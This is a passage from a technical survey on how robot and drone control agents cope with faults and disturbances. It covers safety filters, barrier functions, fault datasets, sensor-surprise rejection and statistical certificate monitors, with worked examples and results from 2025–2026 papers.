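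Tests on real robots are usually small. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) describes ten trials per condition with a real arm whose camera image goes black or freezes. An operator notes whether the arm drops an object or hits something it should not. Even if there were no accidents in a condition's ten trials, the true accident rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

### Recorded faults

Recordings of real faults exist mainly for drones. The DronePropA data, which *A Metamorphic Artificial Age Score Decision-Support Prototype* (2026) uses, contain 130 real flights with healthy and damaged propellers. Another collection, RflyMAD, consists mostly of data from simulations or from hardware connected to a simulator, according to *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026). *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026) has the largest set of real flights, with 1,396 flight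 logs and over 52 hours in the air. Its faults occurred naturally and include mechanical and electrical problems as well as errors in position and height.

Researchers collected these logs to develop fault detectors. A log cannot show how a different agent would have fared, because different actions would have changed what followed. To test an agent using the logs, an engineer would have to extract the faults, including how long they last and which ones occur together, and inject them into a simulator. RoboStress, LIBERO-RIG and Robust-Gymnasium do not do this.

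Even the largest collection provides little evidence of how often rare faults occur. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that it may take hundreds of flights to encounter a single natural anomaly. By the rule of three, a fault that never appears in 52 hours of flight could still occur as often as once every 17 hours.

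## Filters and monitors that act while the agent runs

Before an agent enters service, engineers can use simulation and fault injection to estimate how often it will fail. They can also add components that work while the agent runs. A *safety filter* checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces actions that look dangerous. A *monitor* checks whether the machine still behaves as the disturbance model predicts, but doesn't change the actions.

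### How a safety filter works

A filter needs a prediction, a safe set and a backup action. Take a drone that must stay at least ten centimetres above the floor and whose motors can produce 2.25 times the thrust needed to hover, like the simulated Crazyflie in the first section. At full thrust it slows a descent at 1.25 times the acceleration of gravity g. From a downward speed v, its stopping distance is

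v² / (2 · 1.25 · g)

When the drone descends at one metre per second, its stopping distance at full thrust is 4.1 centimetres. The safe set contains every state in which the drone's height is at least ten centimetres plus the stopping distance. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the agent's action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it commands full thrust, which can still stop the drone before its height falls below ten centimetres.

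The proof of safety involves only the filter and the drone's physics, so nobody has to verify the agent, which can be a network of any size. Many filters express the safe set with a barrier function h, as in the section on guarantees, and allow only actions that keep h from falling too fast.

### How disturbances get past the filter

Suppose the agent keeps the drone descending at one metre per second, and the filter commands full thrust when the height reading reaches 14.1 centimetres. The table shows what happens if one of the filter's assumptions is wrong:

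| Disturbance | Real stopping distance | Lowest real height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 cm | 10 cm |
| Height reading 5 cm too high | 4.1 cm | 5 cm |
| Downward gust of half the drone's weight | 6.8 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Motors at 60 per cent of normal thrust | 14.6 cm | hits the floor |

The filter reads the same sensor as the agent, so a wrong reading affects both. If the reading freezes at one metre, the filter never intervenes. The backup action passes through the same weak motors as the agent's actions. A filter that runs on the same chip as the policy can also suffer the same compute faults.

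*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) demonstrates the sensor problem on a real Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from the section on actuator faults. When there were errors in its estimate of its own position, the robot collided with an obstacle while using a standard filter. It got through the obstacle field with a filter trained to allow for such errors.

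The filter's model of the machine can also be wrong. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha, 2026) points out that the model must be accurate in the states the agent visits. The paper's filter prevented every violation of the constraints it covered on six simulated tasks, including drone flight. On walking and running robots, it allowed violations of a speed limit in up to 2.4 per cent of steps. It also failed on one of two navigation tasks, the one where the actuators had less influence over the robot's motion.

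Agents can come to depend on a filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), some agents trained with a filter that corrected their actions but got no reward for avoiding danger themselves. They did well with the filter and much worse without it. If a sensor fault disables the filter during operation, such an agent will do little to avoid danger on its own.

### Tightening the safe set

The usual remedy is to shrink the safe set until it allows for the worst expected disturbance. The drone's filter must act five centimetres earlier to cover a reading that is five centimetres too high, and it must use the longer stopping distance to cover motors at 60 per cent. With both margins, the fastest descent it permits at a reading of 20 centimetres falls from 1.57 to 0.59 metres per second, even when the sensor and motors are working properly. Kushwaha found a much larger performance loss on the walking and running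 robots, which lost most of their reward when the margin was large enough for a guarantee.

Sometimes no safety margin is enough to keep the drone in the air. With its motors at 60 per cent, the drone can lift 1.35 times its weight. If a gust also pushes it down with a force of half its weight, it needs 1.5 times its weight in thrust to hover, so it sinks whatever the filter does. A tighter safe set would let it survive either problem alone, but no safe set exists if both persist.

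Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *BRACE*. For a machine with limited actuators and a given barrier condition, every safe state has a permitted action that meets the condition as long as the disturbance stays below a threshold size. Above that threshold, there is at least one safe state where no permitted action meets the condition for some direction of disturbance. The machine may still avoid harm there, because the condition is stricter than safety requires, but the filter's proof no longer applies.

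Gaussian disturbances have no worst case, so a filter can only limit the probability of failure. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow an action only if the expected next value of h is at least κ times its current value, where κ lies between 0 and 1. For κ = 1, their bound is

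P(leaving the safe set within K steps) ≤ T + K · exp(−δ² / (2σ²))

Here σ limits the random variation of h in one step, and δ is a cut-off that the engineer chooses. The second term covers single pushes larger than δ. The first covers smaller pushes that add up:

T = (b/(a + b))^(a + b) · e^a, with a = h₀/δ and b = K·σ²/δ²

where h₀ is the starting value of h. With h₀ = 1, σ = 0.05, K = 100 and δ = 0.25, the bound is 0.21. If h follows a simple random walk that just meets the condition, the true probability is about 0.04. But if the real noise is twice as strong as assumed, the true probability is about 0.29, which is above the bound.

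### A filter under wrong masses and unexpected forces

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested a filter under disturbances that it was not designed for. Their agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a simulated drone, and also choose how long to hold each action. The filter predicts the machine's angle at the end of that time:

predicted angle = angle + τ · (angular speed) + ½ · τ² · (angular acceleration)

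where τ is the holding time, and the acceleration comes from a simplified linear model. If the predicted angle exceeds a threshold, the filter shortens τ to its minimum and hands control to a classical feedback controller. The threshold is low enough for this backup controller to act before it runs out of motor power. On the pendulum, it leaves a margin of only 1.9 degrees.

The researchers changed the masses by 30 per cent without telling the filter. With a lighter pendulum, which swings faster than the filter predicts, interventions rose from zero to 30 per cent of steps, but the pendulum stayed stable in all 100 episodes. With a heavier pendulum, interventions rose to 5 per cent. Training with random masses eliminated the interventions for the lighter pendulum but not for the heavier one.

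They then added forces that the filter's model left out. The table shows the share of steps on which the filter intervened:

| Added force | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Drone in a vertical plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| Constant, weaker | 26% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Constant, stronger | 89% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Periodic, weaker | 5% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Periodic, stronger | 77% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
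| Random kicks, weaker | 38% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Random kicks, stronger | 42% | 0% | 1.0% |

Every episode ended safely. Haroon and colleagues write that interventions grew steadily with the size of the disturbance, which is true for the pendulum but not for every case in the table. In all three columns, the figures without added force match those of the agents trained with random masses, so the tests probably used those agents.

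The strongest constant force on the pendulum was a quarter of the motor's maximum torque. At that level the backup controller was in charge for almost nine steps out of ten, so the absence of failures is better evidence for the backup's safety than for the trained agent's. By the rule of three, 100 episodes per condition without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent.

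The drone's steady figures are weak evidence of robustness because the added force changed its thrust, and so mainly its height, while the filter's angle test checks its tilt. A filter can remain inactive because the machine is safe or because the disturbance affects something the filter does not check.

None of the tests included sensor noise. The proof covers the linear model without disturbances, and shows that a combined measure of the machine's deviation does not grow while the backup acts, though the angle may still grow for a while. For a more realistic drone with 12 state variables, the proof fails at the chosen minimum holding time. The filter never intervened in the reported tests of that drone's final agent, so its backup was not tested there.

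### Estimating the disturbance in flight

A filter can be less cautious if it measures the disturbance instead of assuming the worst case. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a real Crazyflie drone through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from its rotors bounced back off the walls. At each step, their program subtracted the predicted motion from the actual motion and treated the difference as the disturbance. A regression model used recent disturbances to predict their mean and standard deviation over the next few steps. The filter allowed for disturbances within three standard deviations of the predicted mean.

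For each action, the filter calculated the set of all states the drone could reach under those disturbances. It accepted the action if this set touched no obstacle and the drone could get back to its current state. Otherwise a classical controller took over.

In the canyon, the filter accepted on average 63 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 25 per cent when it used fixed worst-case limits. This shows how much more the fixed limits restricted the agent, but the team made only five flights with each version, too few to tell us much about whether the looser limits raise the risk of a crash. The agent also learned by imitating the backup controller rather than from rewards, so the filter may have accepted more of its actions than it would from an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

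Disturbances can exceed the estimated limits. Even if the disturbances were Gaussian and the estimates perfect, about one value every seven seconds would fall outside the limits at the drone's 50 steps a second. Sudden changes are also hard to predict from recent data, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that their method does not cover a person abruptly pushing the drone. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the experiment avoided the sensor errors of an ordinary flight.

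### Rejecting surprising sensor readings

Designers can also filter what the agent observes, an alternative that *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) considers for drones with poor satellite navigation. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, do this with a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the agent's situation will develop. Before a reading arrives, the model gives each possible situation z a probability p(z). The reading changes this to q(z). The surprise is

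Σ q(z) · ln(q(z)/p(z))

Suppose the model assigns a 1 per cent probability to there being a car ahead. A reading that raises it to 2 per cent has a surprise of 0.004, and one that raises it to 90 per cent has a surprise of 3.8.

With several sensors, the program uses the combination that causes the least surprise and ignores the other sensors. The agent trains with sensors randomly missing so that it can work without them. With a single camera, the program compares each image with the model's reconstruction of it. If the error is more than five standard deviations from its normal average, the agent ignores the image and acts on the model's prediction.

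The researchers tested the method in two simulators, CARLA for driving and Safety Gymnasium for robots among hazards. They corrupted the readings with Gaussian noise, glare, blocked areas, jitter in brightness or contrast, colour fringes and delays. As more sensors failed in CARLA, the ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below, while the new method usually kept the highest score. An agent trained with Gaussian noise did about as well as the new method against that noise, but worse against other faults. With a single camera, the share of corrupted images mattered more than how badly they were corrupted.

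In the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always stayed intact, but a power failure or heavy rain could disrupt all of them at once. The model's predictions also become less accurate the longer the agent relies on them. Most of the results are task scores, which do not measure how likely a crash is.

Real dangers are surprising too. A car that suddenly pulls out produces the same jump from 1 to 90 per cent as a corrupted image, and an agent that rejected the image would drive on as if the road were clear. An agent may also accept faulty readings from a frozen sensor, because they may cause no surprise if the model expects little to change. Delayed images, simulated by repeating old frames, lowered the scores of every method.

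### Betting against a certificate

A monitor can test the assumptions behind a proof while the machine runs. Giacobbe and colleagues built one for supermartingale certificates, which require that a function V of the state, on average, either does not rise or falls at a given rate. V often rises by chance even when this requirement holds, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps.

Their example is a robot that approaches a target in steps of 0.01. According to the model, it slips back by the same distance with probability 0.25. V is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor works as follows:

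1. It scores each step by how much V changed compared with the permitted average change. After scaling, a slip scores +0.75 and a forward step −0.25. If the slip rate is really 0.25, the average score is zero.
2. It starts with a wealth of 1 and sets a stake between 0 and 1 before each step. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + stake × score. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875.
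3. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

At a slip rate of 0.25, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The 5 per cent limit on false alarms therefore holds for the whole run, however long it lasts. A monitor that tested each step separately at the 5 per cent level would raise a false alarm about once in 20 steps.

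This limit holds for any rule that sets the stake before the next score is known. A good rule only makes the alarm come sooner. Giacobbe and colleagues compared rules that predict the next score from all past scores equally, mainly from recent ones, or mainly from those in similar states. The table shows how many of 50 simulated runs ended in an alarm:

| Fault | All scores | Recent scores | Similar states |
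|---|---|---|---|
| Control effect reduced by 20% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Control effect reduced by 5% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tank system, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tank system, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

In the building and the tanks, the certificate fails only in some states and holds on average over the run. A monitor will miss these failures unless it compares steps from similar states, because the steps where the certificate holds offset them in the average.

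The monitor also needs the true state. With a noisy sensor, a reading that is too low by chance tends to be followed by a higher one. A rule that bets after low readings could gain wealth even when the certificate is valid, and the 5 per cent limit would no longer hold.

### Why small faults take so long to find

A lasting fault adds a little to each step's score, so its effect on the total grows in proportion to the number of steps, n, while the random variation in the total grows only with √n. The fault stands out once its effect exceeds the random variation. Halving the size of the fault roughly quadruples the number of steps this takes.

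The robot's slip rate shows the same pattern. With the best constant stake, the typical time to an alarm is ln 20 divided by the average growth in the logarithm of the wealth:

| True slip rate (0.25 assumed) | Steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | about 55 |
| 0.30 | about 470 |
| 0.26 | about 11,300 |

In the tests with weakened control, the 20 per cent loss raised the average score about four times as much as the 5 per cent loss. The monitor detected the 20 per cent loss after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations, depending on the betting rule. Detecting the 5 per cent loss should take about 16 times as long, or roughly 22,000 to 36,000 observations, which fits the low number of alarms.

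At a hundred observations a second, a certificate monitor would take 13 to 23 seconds to detect even the larger fault. That is far too slow for the drone in the first section, which had little more than a second to respond to a 10 per cent loss of thrust. The monitor is therefore better suited to gradual wear than to sudden failures, which a filter or the agent itself has to handle.

Even a slightly higher slip rate, as in the earlier example of the slipping robot, can make a certificate badly wrong long before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

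### After the alarm

Giacobbe and colleagues leave for future work how to respond to an alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car with failed sensors could pull over, but not every machine has a safe way to stop.

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real. Suppose one flight in 100 has a fault, the monitor always catches it, and 5 per cent of healthy flights produce a false alarm. Out of 10,000 flights, there are 100 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 17 per cent of alarms are real. If the fault causes a crash in 30 per cent of affected flights, continuing after an alarm leads to a crash about 5 per cent of the time, which is safer than an emergency landing that wrecks the drone one time in ten.

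Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 cuts the limit on false alarms to 0.1 per cent, and 91 per cent of alarms are then real. Reaching the higher level takes only about 2.3 times as long, because the wealth grows exponentially under a lasting fault. An engineer could use both levels: the drone might slow down and keep further from obstacles at 20, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and land at 1,000.

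Some agents infer which motor has failed and change how they move, as described in the section on actuator faults. When the disturbance is outside the machine, an agent can take a different route. Choi and colleagues trained a planner that sets a drone's direction and speed twice a second, using an estimate of the wind calculated from the drone's deviations. A conventional controller then follows the plan, running 40 times a second. When the wind is too strong for the drone to hold its path past an obstacle, the planner can choose a path with more room.

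They tested it on a real Crazyflie drone, using blowers that pushed the drone sideways with a force of 0.2 to 0.6 times its weight. The obstacles existed only in software. With winds from opposite sides in two zones, the drone reached its goal safely in 16 of 20 flights, compared with 11 for a planner without the wind estimate. With wind from one side only, it succeeded in 13 flights, compared with 5. The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second is harder to explain that way.

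Even with the estimate, the drone failed in 11 of the 40 flights, and Choi and colleagues offer no guarantee in advance. The method also depends on reliable position readings. If the position estimate drifts sideways, the planner may treat the drift as wind and steer the drone off a safe path.
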